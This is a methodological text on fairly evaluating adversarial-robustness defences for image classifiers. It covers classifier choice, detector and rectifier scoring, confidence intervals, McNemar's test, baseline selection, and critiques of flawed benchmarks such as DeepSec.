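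The table lists the classifier used with each defence, so readers can see where the classifiers differ, and an appendix makes it possible to estimate the effect. Moving the paper's four purifiers to WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points under an $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255. This gain hardly matters for the best variant, which leads DiffPure, a 2022 diffusion-based purifier, by about 20 points, but it changes the comparison for the simplest one. That variant scores 40.53% on WRN-28-10, below DiffPure's 42.20% on WRN-70-16, but on the larger network it ties with DiffPure at 42.21%.

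Using a smaller classifier can lower a defence's score. DiffPure fell from 42.20% to 38.02% when the classifier changed from WRN-70-16 to a ResNet-50. When a purifier's training also involves a classifier, two results could accurately carry the same classifier label even if the purifier was trained with different networks. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned their best variant using WRN-28-10, then put it in front of WRN-70-16 without retraining, where it scored 58.37%. Their other result for that variant on WRN-70-16, presumably after fine-tuning with that network, is 63.94%.

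Classifier labels can also be wrong. Two other comparisons in the same appendix name WRN-70-16 as the CIFAR-10 classifier. Six of their scores should match the WRN-70-16 results for the same purifiers under $L_2$ attack, but none does, and five match the WRN-28-10 results to two decimal places. Perhaps someone mislabelled the classifier or copied the numbers from the other experiment, but readers cannot tell which.

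### Borrowed robustness and extra data

If one defence is applied to an ordinary classifier and another to an adversarially trained one, the second defence's score includes robustness the classifier already had, which can be large. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy and their adversarially trained one had 65.4%, with no other defence on either.

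Adversarial training could help or hurt a rectifier. It flattened the boundaries, which should suit a method that treats them as straight, but it also tended to put a wider mixture of wrong classes near each image, which should make the right class harder to find. Only a test on the same network would show whether the overall effect is good or bad.

Reporting the undefended classifier's accuracy under attack exposes this problem if the attack is strong enough. Dou and colleagues ran three attacks on their plain WRN-28-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 19.15% under Square, 1.23% under RayS and 0.00% under FAB. If they had used only Square, the network would have seemed somewhat robust without any defence.

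Extra training data causes a similar problem, and any model in the system may have used it. Dou and colleagues compare their purifiers with three adversarially trained networks that used a million extra training images. Their best purifier scores 75.83% under AutoAttack, a standard, fixed set of attacks, compared with 63.35% for the best of the three networks. A column in their table marks only the adversarially trained networks as using extra data.

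Dou and colleagues describe the best of those three networks as one that used a diffusion model to enlarge its training set. Both sides therefore use a generative model, one during training and the other at test time. A fair comparison requires stating which real images each generative model learned from.

### What MNIST and CIFAR-10 can support

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and warned that findings on MNIST may not hold on CIFAR-10. The detector that worked best on MNIST was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10. Another detector, which trains the network to put adversarial images into an extra class, caught 98.5% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's own attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it could catch 70% only by also flagging 40% of clean images as adversarial.

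The geometry of the two datasets may explain this. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, so most can change in only one direction without leaving the allowed range. Paiton and colleagues found that most MNIST adversarial examples lie in a thin strip between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range. They found at least 50 independent directions towards a nearby boundary for every CIFAR-10 image they tried, but fewer than 30 for over 95% of the MNIST images. The boundary is also much further away on MNIST. In experiments by Morimoto and colleagues, CW perturbations were about nine times as long on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

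MNIST is still useful for finding bugs and for experiments that need many training runs, such as measuring variation between seeds. A defence that fails on MNIST has a serious problem, but success there is very little evidence that it will work on photographs.

CIFAR-10 is a better test. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner considered it reasonable but expected that researchers would eventually need harder datasets, and recent results suggest that they do. One of the fine-tuned purifiers of Dou and colleagues beats DiffPure by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 with WRN-70-16, but trails it by 0.7 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at half the budget. Kao and colleagues found a larger reversal, in which JPEG compression made iGOS worse under FGSM with $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 but raised its success under the same attack by 23.1 points on a fifteen-class subset of ImageNet. In both cases the classifiers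 changed as well as the images, so the dataset may not be the only cause. A lead on CIFAR-10 is evidence about small images and the networks tested, and does not establish a general ranking of defences.

### Fixing and publishing the classifier

These steps make it possible for someone else to use exactly the same classifier, or to notice that they have not.

1. Use the earlier method's own weights if they are public. If they are not, train several copies that differ only in their seed, run both defences on every copy, and report how the difference between them varies.

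2. Put the input scaling inside the model, so that every attack and defence works on pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget always means the same thing.

3. Publish a hash of the checkpoint, the file that holds the trained weights. A hash such as SHA-256 is a short string computed from the file's contents, and changing a single byte almost certainly produces a different one. It doesn't cover the code that loads the weights, so record the library versions and publish the predicted label for every test image as well.

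4. Report clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images. If it differs from the earlier paper's figure by more than a few images when the weights are supposedly identical, look for a scaling error before running anything else.

5. Report the undefended classifier's accuracy under the strongest available attack, with the norm and budget of the main comparison. For a rectifier, add the average length of the smallest successful perturbations and how often each wrong class occurs.

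6. State whether the classifier is adversarially trained, and list the training data for it and for every auxiliary model.

7. Release the checkpoint together with the paper. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, promise the code and weights of their diffusion-based purifier on publication, but a promise is no help to a researcher who needs the files now. Carlini and Wagner had to re-implement seven of their ten detection methods because no code was available, even after they had contacted the researchers.

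## Choosing the test images and the score

Two papers can use the same classifier but test different images or count different outcomes. For each attack in their main experiment, Morimoto and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The resulting rectification rates show how the method would perform on images flagged by a detector that makes no mistakes.

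Such rates are reasonable for studying a rectifier on its own, but they do not belong in the same table column as a purifier's robust accuracy.

### From rectification rate to end-to-end accuracy

Converting one score into the other takes five more quantities besides the rectification rate $r$, which here means the share of *detected* adversarial examples that get their original label back:

- $a$, the base classifier's accuracy on clean images
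- $s$, the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds
- $d$, the share of those successful attacks that the detector flags
- $f$, the false alarm rate, or the share of correctly classified clean images that the detector flags by mistake
- $k$, the share of those falsely flagged images that still have the right label after rectification

A clean image that the classifier gets right stays right if the detector leaves it alone, or if the rectifier does no damage after a false alarm. This gives

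$$A_{\text{clean}} \approx a\,(1 - f + fk).$$

Under attack, a successfully attacked image ends up right only if the detector catches it and the rectifier then recovers the label. Where the attack fails, suppose that the attacker submits the original image. Then

$$A_{\text{attack}} \approx a\,\big[\,s\,d\,r + (1-s)(1-f+fk)\,\big].$$

Both formulas leave out images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A false alarm may correct a few of these by luck, so the true figures can be slightly higher.

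With a perfect detector ($d = 1$, $f = 0$) and an attack that always succeeds, $A_{\text{attack}}$ shrinks to $ar$.

The attack success rate can greatly change what a rectification rate means. In a speech-recognition experiment, Morimoto and colleagues left out the LocalSearch attack because it succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A rectifier that corrected none of those successful attacks would have a rectification rate of zero but would lose only 0.3% of the correct answers.

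$A_{\text{attack}}$ still measures accuracy under one attack, whereas robust accuracy counts an image only if it is classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, including zero. A false alarm that causes a clean image to be misclassified therefore lowers robust accuracy too.

### The re-attack behind a real detector

Morimoto and colleagues supply most of these quantities in their Experiment 3, which puts the re-attack behind an actual detector. The detector comes from *Attack as Defense* (2021). It attacks each input and counts the steps needed to change the label. Adversarial examples usually need few steps, so an unusually low count marks an input as adversarial. Here are the CIFAR-10 results with BIM inside the detector and FGSM as the re-attack:

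| Original attack | Detected | Right label from the whole system | Implied rectification rate | Rate in Experiment 1a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.812 | 0.632 | 0.778 | 0.992 |
| BIM | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.956 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| CW | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The fourth column is the third divided by the second. This division is valid because, as Morimoto and colleagues point out, the method can rectify only inputs that the detector has flagged.

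Under FGSM, the detector misses 19% of the adversarial examples and the rectifier fails on 22% of those it receives, so the system gets 63% right. Multiplying the separate scores, 0.812 for detection and 0.992 for rectification, would have given an estimate of 81%.

Which images the detector catches is probably not the cause. Morimoto and colleagues tried four versions of the detector, which caught between 52% and 84% of the FGSM images, and the implied rectification rate was between 0.78 and 0.79 for all four.

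That leaves the classifier and the attack, and both changed between the two experiments. Morimoto and colleagues say that they trained new classifiers for Experiment 3, following the set-up in *Attack as Defense*. That paper has two set-ups for CIFAR-10, one with a 12-layer network that is 80.3% accurate on test images and one with a GoogLeNet that reaches 90.5%, and the 2026 paper does not specify which one it followed. (Its four attacks match the first set-up, while its ImageNet network matches the second.)

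Both set-ups fix the FGSM budget for CIFAR-10 at 0.05. If Morimoto and colleagues kept that budget, the perturbations had an $L_2$ length of up to $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$, compared with an average of 1.1 in Experiment 1a, where Foolbox searched for the smallest step that worked. Many images would then have been well inside the wrong region, where a re-attack is harder. This seems the likelier explanation, since the scores for CW and BIM barely changed, but the published figures cannot rule out the classifier as the cause.

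The summary figures make the drop hard to see. For one configuration, Morimoto and colleagues divide accuracy by detection, both averaged over four attacks, and get 96%. They conclude that the method can rectify adversarial examples without degrading the detector's performance. For FGSM alone, the same configuration's accuracy is 0.427 and its detection is 0.524, a ratio of 81%.

An average over attacks is the wrong summary because the attacker chooses which attack to use. The system in the table averages 0.887, but an attacker who always used FGSM would reduce its score to 0.632. An attacker who could pick the best of the four attacks for each image might reduce it further. If all the tests used the same images, the share that survives all four attacks and also escapes a false alarm is between 0.415 and 0.632, but finding the exact value would require per-image results.

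### What a false alarm costs

The same system scored 86.6% on clean images. This is exactly the detector's own accuracy on clean images, so the score must exclude the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If the base classifier is 90.5% accurate, the whole system gets about 78% of all clean test images right, and about 57% when FGSM succeeds on every image it attacks.

The detector's score and the system's score match because the re-attack always changes the label, which makes $k = 0$. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the design. Other rectifiers need not always change the label. For instance, a majority vote over noisy copies often leaves a clean image's label unchanged.

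Nobody has measured $k$ for iGOS. Kao and colleagues tried some of their other modifications on a few original images and found that blurring harmed them less than deleting pixels. They considered the effect on original images outside their scope because they assumed a strong detector. A comparison on adversarial examples alone doesn't measure how little a method harms original images, so it favours the re-attack on this point.

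How much this matters depends on how often attacks occur. If we count only images that the classifier gets right when clean, and a share $\pi$ of them arrive as successful FGSM attacks, the classifier without a defence is right on $1 - \pi$ of them. With the detector and the re-attack, it is right on $0.866(1-\pi) + 0.632\pi$, which is higher only if $\pi$ is above about 17%. In a system attacked less often than that, the defence would cause more errors than it prevented, although an operator might accept that if the errors under attack were the dangerous ones.

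Tuning a detector to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more adversarial images, and vice versa. *Attack as Defense* sets its threshold to give 10% false alarms on 1,000 clean images. In its MNIST tests, a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 12.5% to 2.0%, but detection fell from 99.2% to 96.2%.

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off can be much worse. One of the detectors in Experiment 3, which uses a black-box attack to count steps, raises false alarms on only 3.6% of clean images but catches barely half of the FGSM examples. With the same re-attack applied after detection, the system classifies 41.6% of the FGSM images correctly. This system is the better choice if fewer than about 31% of inputs are attacks, and the worse one otherwise. A comparison of two rectifiers should therefore use the same detector at the same threshold and report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

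Papers on purifiers usually give both. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *NAPPure* that their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images drops from 96.68% to 89.65% with the purifier for ordinary additive attacks in front of it. A rectifier can be compared with that figure only through $A_{\text{clean}}$.

### How many images the 2022 scores rest on

Kao and colleagues do not report how many images they tested, but the number can be inferred from scores printed to three decimals. With 43 images, every score is a multiple of 1/43, and most three-decimal numbers do not match one when rounded. In the CIFAR-10 column for FGSM under $L_\infty$, 0.093 is 4/43, 0.279 is 12/43, 0.512 is 22/43 and 0.581 is 25/43. Eight of the ten entries fit, and no other denominator below 86 fits all eight. The two exceptions are the autoencoder and random pixel replacement, whose score looks like an average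 over several runs.

A larger multiple of 43, such as 86 images, would also fit the scores, but only if all the counts were even. With thousands of images, seven different scores would all have to be multiples of 1/43 by chance, which is too unlikely to take seriously.

The same check gives 47 images for CW and 59 for BIM under $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, with the same two exceptions. On MNIST, 54 fits every entry for FGSM under $L_\infty$. For BIM under $L_2$ on CIFAR-10, 59 fits most entries but not the 0.616 for iGOS itself. No single small number works for CW on MNIST, where the two iGOS variants score 0.969 and 0.972, which fit 62/64 and 35/36. Perhaps some methods were tested on different numbers of images within one column. These counts are all inferred from rounded figures, and Kao and colleagues could confirm or correct them.

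If the counts are right, the scores carry a good deal of sampling error. The textbook interval $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ behaves badly for small samples and for scores near 1. For 44 out of 47 it extends past 100%. Wilson's interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ images and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

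The intervals below assume the inferred counts for iGOS, and 1,000 images per attack for the re-attack, as in Experiment 1a.

| Test | Method | Count | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM $L_\infty$ | iGOS | 25/43 | 0.581 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM $L_\infty$ | Re-attack | 990/1,000 | 0.990 | 0.982 to 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | iGOS | 44/47 | 0.936 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | Re-attack | 1,000/1,000 | 1.000 | 0.996 to 1.000 |
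| MNIST, FGSM $L_\infty$ | iGOS | 48/54 | 0.889 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| MNIST, FGSM $L_\infty$ | Re-attack | 999/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.994 to 1.000 |

The FGSM gap on CIFAR-10 is 41 points, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 56, so sampling error alone does not explain it. The lead under CW is 6.4 points, with an interval of about 2 to 17, which makes it much less certain relative to its size. Sampling error does not explain the instability of iGOS either, because its scores under FGSM and CW are too far apart to arise by chance in samples of 43 and 47 images.

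They do change what smaller differences mean. Adding JPEG compression to iGOS changed the figures in the published CIFAR-10 row by up to 6.9 points, or three images out of 43.

This kind of interval covers only the uncertainty from the random choice of test images, not the effect of a different classifier, a larger perturbation or a weak attack. DiffPure's original 70.64% on CIFAR-10 would have had a margin of about four points, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later researchers still judged its gains to be overestimated.

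### Comparing two methods image by image

When both defences are tested on the same images, most of the sampling error affects them equally. An image that is hard for one defence is usually hard for the other, so a sample with too many hard images lowers both scores. A paired test uses this by ignoring every image on which the two defences do equally well.

The usual choice is McNemar's test. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing medical AI, describes it for exactly this case of two classifiers and one dataset. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new method gets right, and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these images is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, and

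$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty.

Suppose that on 1,000 images both methods are right on 860 and both wrong on 40. The new method alone is right on 60, and the old one alone on 40, so the new method scores 92% and the old one 90%. The statistic is $20^2/100 = 4.00$, just above the threshold of 3.84. Many textbooks add a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives $19^2/100 = 3.61$, which is below the threshold.

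So the conclusion depends on which version of the test a paper used. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the false-positive rates of five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The corrected version's rate never exceeded 3.6%, against a target of 5%, so it misses real differences needlessly, and they advise against reporting it. The plain version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

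They recommend a variant called mid-$p$, which stayed below 5% throughout. Its p-value is the exact two-sided binomial probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, minus the probability of the observed split itself. For 60 against 40 it is 0.046. An easy rule is to use the plain statistic in general and switch to mid-$p$ when $b + c$ is below 20, as *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* does.

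A 60 to 40 split is still not strong evidence, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from almost zero to 4 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap would require about 2,000 images if the methods disagree on a tenth of them.

The same 2-point gap can also be strong or weak evidence of a difference between the methods. If the new method is right on 20 images that the old one gets wrong, and the old one is right on none that the new one gets wrong, the statistic is 20. If those counts are 260 and 240, it is 0.8. The two accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases, so there is good reason to publish a file with one line per test image, showing whether each method was right or wrong.

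Pairing requires the same original images, but the perturbed versions can differ, so each defence can face an attack built for it and McNemar's test still applies to the outcomes. Including only successful attacks can break the pairing, because an attack may succeed against one defence and fail against the other, leaving different images in the two sets. It is safer to draw the images at random before attacking anything, keep any that the classifier gets wrong, and publish the index numbers of the whole sample.

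Tests of diffusion-based purifiers often use 512 images because attacking these systems is slow. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports that each attack iteration takes 50 to 150 function evaluations. At 50% accuracy, a score from 512 images has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points either way, compared with about 1 point for all 10,000 test images.

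*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* checks its subset by comparing earlier defences' scores on it with their scores on the full test set. Most differ by less than 1.5 points, and the ranking stays the same. This is reassuring about that subset, but it is little help in judging gaps of a few points between new methods, because the score of one ImageNet model changed by 1.8 points, from 29.22% to 31.06%.

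*NAPPure* reports results on a subset of 512 CIFAR-10 images. Under an ordinary additive attack, its purifier scores 82.81% and DiffPure scores 79.10%, or 424 and 405 images correct. If the scores came from independent samples, chance could explain the gap of 19 images. If both methods faced the same images, as they presumably did, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the plain McNemar test only when no more than 93 images were classified correctly by just one method. The paper gives only the totals, so readers cannot run this test.

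Testing many columns also raises the chance of a false positive. With eight independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one difference will be "significant" at the 5% level. It helps to name the main comparison before running any experiments.

### Repeated runs and seeds

Some defences draw random numbers for every image, and many attacks start from a random point, so a second run on the same images gives a slightly different score. *ADBM* (2024) reports a standard deviation of about 1% over three runs of its adaptive attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs on a fixed subset of 512 images.

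Such a "± 1" measures only how much the result moves when the random numbers change and the images stay the same, so it understates the uncertainty of the score. At 50% accuracy on 512 images, the standard error of a single run is 2.2 points. If 1 point of that comes from the random numbers, the choice of images contributes $\sqrt{2.2^2 - 1^2} \approx 2.0$ points, which extra runs cannot reduce. Averaging many runs would narrow the 95% margin only from 4.3 points to 3.9, while doubling the number of images would narrow it to 3.1.

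Retraining the classifier is a separate source of variation. Suppose the new method leads by 3.1, 1.2, 2.6, 0.4 and 2.7 points on five copies trained from different seeds. The mean lead is 2.0 points and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the standard error is $1.15/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.51$. With only five values, the multiplier comes from the $t$ distribution and is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

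That interval describes what would happen if someone retrained the classifier and tested it on the same images. To estimate the uncertainty due to the images, you can average each image's result over the five copies and then compute the standard error across images. Pooling the results of five copies tested on 1,000 images does not give 5,000 independent trials, because the same hard images appear five times. McNemar's test on the pooled counts would usually make the difference look more certain than it is.

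## Getting the earlier method's results: quoting, re-running or using a leaderboard

A paired test requires the earlier method's result on every image, and a comparison across seeds requires running that method on every copy of the classifier, so a percentage quoted from an old paper isn't enough for either. Re-running the old method can make it look worse than it is if the new implementation is faulty. An evaluator has to decide which methods to include before deciding how to get their results.

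### Choosing the baselines

A comparison needs to include at least the undefended classifier, the strongest earlier defence under the same threat model, the earlier defence that works most like the new one, and a trivial control such as random noise.

Testing the classifier without the defence takes almost no extra work, and leaving that result out can hide a defence that does harm. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adapt to each input. One of them, AID-purifier, alters an image until an auxiliary network no longer classifies it as attacked. On CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network scored 43.8% with the purifier and 49.3% without it.

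On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the same purifier raised a network's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%. That network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues report that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% on the same task. Anyone who wants a robust classifier would choose the adversarially trained network, so it belongs in the table even though it works quite differently from a purifier.

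The closest earlier methods to the re-attack of Morimoto and colleagues are probably Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer. Both use the classifier's own gradient to perturb an image at test time, and neither needs training. The 2026 experiments include neither method. Morimoto and colleagues discuss several other methods that add corrective perturbations, and distinguish them from the re-attack mainly because they process every input and can lower accuracy on clean images. This fairly describes how those methods normally run, but an evaluator could also apply them only to images that a detector has flagged.

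### How Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer work

Let $x'$ be the incoming image, $\hat y$ the label that the classifier currently gives it, and $L$ the cross-entropy loss. The three methods differ mostly in which loss they change and in which direction:

| Method | Change to the input | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Re-attack | Raises the loss for $\hat y$ | When the label changes |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the sum of the losses for all classes | After 20 steps |
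| Anti-adversary layer | Lowers the loss for $\hat y$ | After 2 steps |

Hedge Defense comes from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*. It first adds uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. It then takes 20 signed gradient steps of 4/255, clipping the result after each one so that it stays within 8/255 of the incoming image, and classifies what comes out. With $K$ classes, and $f$ now standing for the network's output probabilities, the quantity that it raises is

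$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(f(x''),k) = K\,\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,f(x'')\big) + K\log K .$$

Here $x''$ is the perturbed image, $u$ is the distribution that gives every class the same probability, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The steps therefore change the image so that the network's output moves away from equal class probabilities.

With only two classes, the sum is smallest at the decision boundary, where each class has probability one half. Small steps that increase the sum would therefore push an image further into whichever class it was in after the random start, whether or not that class is correct. Wu and colleagues argue that the method should still favour the correct class because adversarial training tends to flatten the loss for the true class around each image. An attack on all classes at once should then do the most damage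 to a wrong class. Their measurements on one adversarially trained network support this. The loss was generally steeper for the wrong class on images that the defence corrected, and for the true class on images that the defence caused the network to misclassify.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, go the other way. Their layer computes

$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma^k} L(f(x'+\gamma^k),\hat y)\big), \qquad \gamma^0 = 0,$$

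for two steps with $\alpha = 0.15$, and then classifies $x'+\gamma^2$. This makes the classifier more confident in the label it had already chosen. The hope is that an attacker who starts from a clean image will find it harder to reduce that confidence.

Alfarra and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about SimBA, an attack that tries small steps in random directions and uses only the network's scores. If the layer moves along the same direction as the attacker, with a step $1-c$ times as long, it cancels all but a fraction $c$ of the attacker's step. The attacker then needs more queries, and fails if the layer's step is at least as long as its own. In practice the layer follows the gradient and has no access to the direction the attacker is trying, so the theorem motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

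If the base classifier mislabels an image, adding the layer will nearly always leave that wrong label unchanged. Croce and colleagues point out that the layer keeps the base classifier's decision boundary, apart from rare numerical effects. Its rectification rate on a fixed set of successful attacks would therefore be close to zero. Yet when Alfarra and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks with the layer in place, the layer appeared to add 19 points on average, a gain that later attacks removed. Readers would have learned very little from including the layer in the 2026 table. Hedge Defense would have been a useful comparison because it can change a wrong label.

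### What random noise can already do

Wu and colleagues ran the control that many papers leave out. They computed attacks against the base classifier and then compared three responses: doing nothing, adding random noise, and running Hedge Defense. These are some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, with every attack limited to 8/255:

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
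|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | PGD | 69.16 | 69.34 | 71.43 |
| Adversarially trained | CW loss | 67.48 | 71.35 | 78.42 |
| Adversarially trained | DeepFool | 71.23 | 75.65 | 79.64 |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | CW loss | 0.00 | 15.97 | 15.66 |
| Ordinary | DeepFool | 0.83 | 74.57 | 74.71 |

On the ordinary classifier, Hedge Defense gains almost 74 points over the undefended network against DeepFool, but noise alone gains only 0.14 points less. On the adversarially trained network, the optimisation clearly improves on noise alone, at least against these static attacks.

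Morimoto and colleagues ran a similar control, a majority vote over 25 noisy copies of each image. In their table it is listed as RS&V, after a text defence that votes over copies with some words replaced by synonyms, so the name doesn't show that it is a control. A label such as "noise vote, adapted from RS&V" would make clear what the experiment tested.

On CIFAR-10 the most successful noise overall had an $L_2$ length of 1.0. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has almost exactly that length on average, so the two papers used noise of about the same size. Voting with the 1.0 noise recovered 69.6% of the DeepFool images and 81.8% of the CW images, while the re-attack recovered all of both. The gap is far wider for LocalSearch, where the vote recovered 17.0% and the re-attack 91.1%. The gradient therefore matters a great deal for LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all for CW on MNIST,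 where the vote does almost as well as the re-attack.

With noise of length 1.0, the noise vote scores higher than the borrowed iGOS figures in four of the six columns that the two experiments share, for instance 0.797 against 0.729 for BIM under $L_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. This doesn't establish that noise is as good as iGOS, since the images differ and 1.0 was the best of several noise sizes. Whether iGOS is better than mild noise with a vote remains open, because the random control in the 2022 paper blacked out pixels, which is a much cruder change, and nobody has run the vote on the 2022 images.

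### Four sources for a baseline's score

There are four usual ways to get a number for an earlier method. The costs here are rough estimates for a small image classifier.

| Source | Cost | Typical errors | Label for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the original paper | Minutes | Different weights, images or attack settings; overestimated robustness | "Reported", with the original classifier, attack and number of images |
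| Leaderboard | Minutes | Different architectures or training data between entries; outdated scores | Name of the entry, attack and date of access |
| Authors' code and weights | Hours to days | Wrong input scaling; changed defaults; settings reduced to fit the hardware | "Re-run", with the code version and every changed setting |
| New implementation | Days to weeks | Bugs; guessed settings; too little training | "Re-implemented", with its score on the original test |

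Quoting published results is underrated. The people who invented a method usually know how to tune it and want it to do well, while researchers comparing it with their own defence have little reason to spend a week searching for a better step size. Quoting also avoids errors caused by bugs in their reimplementation.

Retraining an earlier defence can give a much lower accuracy than its paper reported. Chen and colleagues proposed correcting a network's internal activations at test time, and reported 50% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255. They published code but no trained model, and left some settings undocumented. When Croce and colleagues re-tested this defence and eight others, they trained their own network for it, searched for settings that worked, and got 34.5% with the original kind of attack. That was good enough to test whether a better attack would break the defence, and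 a better attack did break it. But in a table ranking two defences under the weaker attack, using the retrained network's result would have put the older defence 15.5 points below its published accuracy.

Even in this careful study, the summary table lists 34.5% in a column for accuracies reported by the original papers, although according to the text the reported figure is 50% and 34.5% is the new measurement. A reader who took the baseline from the table would present a re-implementation's result as the inventors' own.

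Quoting an old result can also be unfair to the newer method. All nine defences did worse in the re-test than in their own papers, by between about 5 and 52 points. A new defence tested with strong attacks may therefore score lower than an old one tested only with weak attacks. So a quoted number can be too high or too low, and you usually can't tell which from the number alone.

Using the original code and weights removes most of the guesswork, but an evaluator may still have to change something. When Croce and colleagues tested a purifier by Mao and colleagues, they had to cut the batch size from 512 images to 50 to fit the work on one graphics card. This might have weakened the defence, which uses other images in the batch to purify each one. Before trying a stronger attack, they therefore repeated the original tests and obtained 67.0% and 63.9%, close to the original paper's 67.79% and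 63.83%.

For a new implementation too, the right order is to reproduce the published result on the published set-up and then start the comparison. Hedge Defense had no official code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own from the description. Both teams tested the defence on the same adversarially trained network from *RobustBench*. In the original experiment, it raised accuracy from 60.1% to 68.1% against a targeted form of PGD computed on the base classifier. In the re-implementation, it raised accuracy from 59.2% to 65.5% against a similar attack on 1,000 images. The attacks and images were not identical, so the gains of 8.0 and 6.3 points are close enough to suggest that the re-implementation works.

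If the copy scores well below the quoted result, the table should give the quoted and re-run scores in separate rows. The re-run score allows a paired test on the new images, and the quoted score shows that the method may be capable of more.

Adding Hedge Defense to the 2026 paper would have been easy. Wu and colleagues give the full algorithm and all its settings, and it needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image, which is little computation for a simple network. Reimplementing the iGOS rectifier would have been harder because the stopping threshold is missing, but even an imperfect version would have been tested on the same images as the re-attack.

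### DeepSec and the cost of faulty copies

A third party can test many methods at once, so that each author doesn't have to collect baselines. In 2019 Ling and colleagues tried this with DeepSec, a platform that re-implemented many attacks and defences behind one interface. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called its goals laudable but its results fundamentally flawed.

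His most basic objection is that DeepSec computed its attacks against undefended models and tested every defence on the resulting images, while describing the tests as white-box. The tests measured only whether attacks transfer from one model to another.

Several attacks were also too weak because of errors in the code. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DeepSec's JSMA succeeded on 76%, compared with 95% for an existing public implementation. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Chance therefore can't explain the gap to 66%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences in DeepSec's tables, which had no error bars.

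DeepSec's copy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had three faults. It trained on a mix of clean and attacked images instead of attacked images only, used a small network when the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above it. None of these faults would make a program crash, and the network still trains and produces plausible scores, but it performs worse than it should.

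Some of the tables also compared percentages with different denominators. One attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time against this defence, and a stronger, iterative version only 16.3% of the time. The 39% was of the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while the 16.3% was of all 1,000. The weaker attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the stronger one on 163.

DeepSec summarised each defence by averaging over its attacks, and even over different norms. Carlini pointed out that a score of 60% would then mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random, and then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Some of the budgets were also meaningless, since changing each pixel value by up to 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

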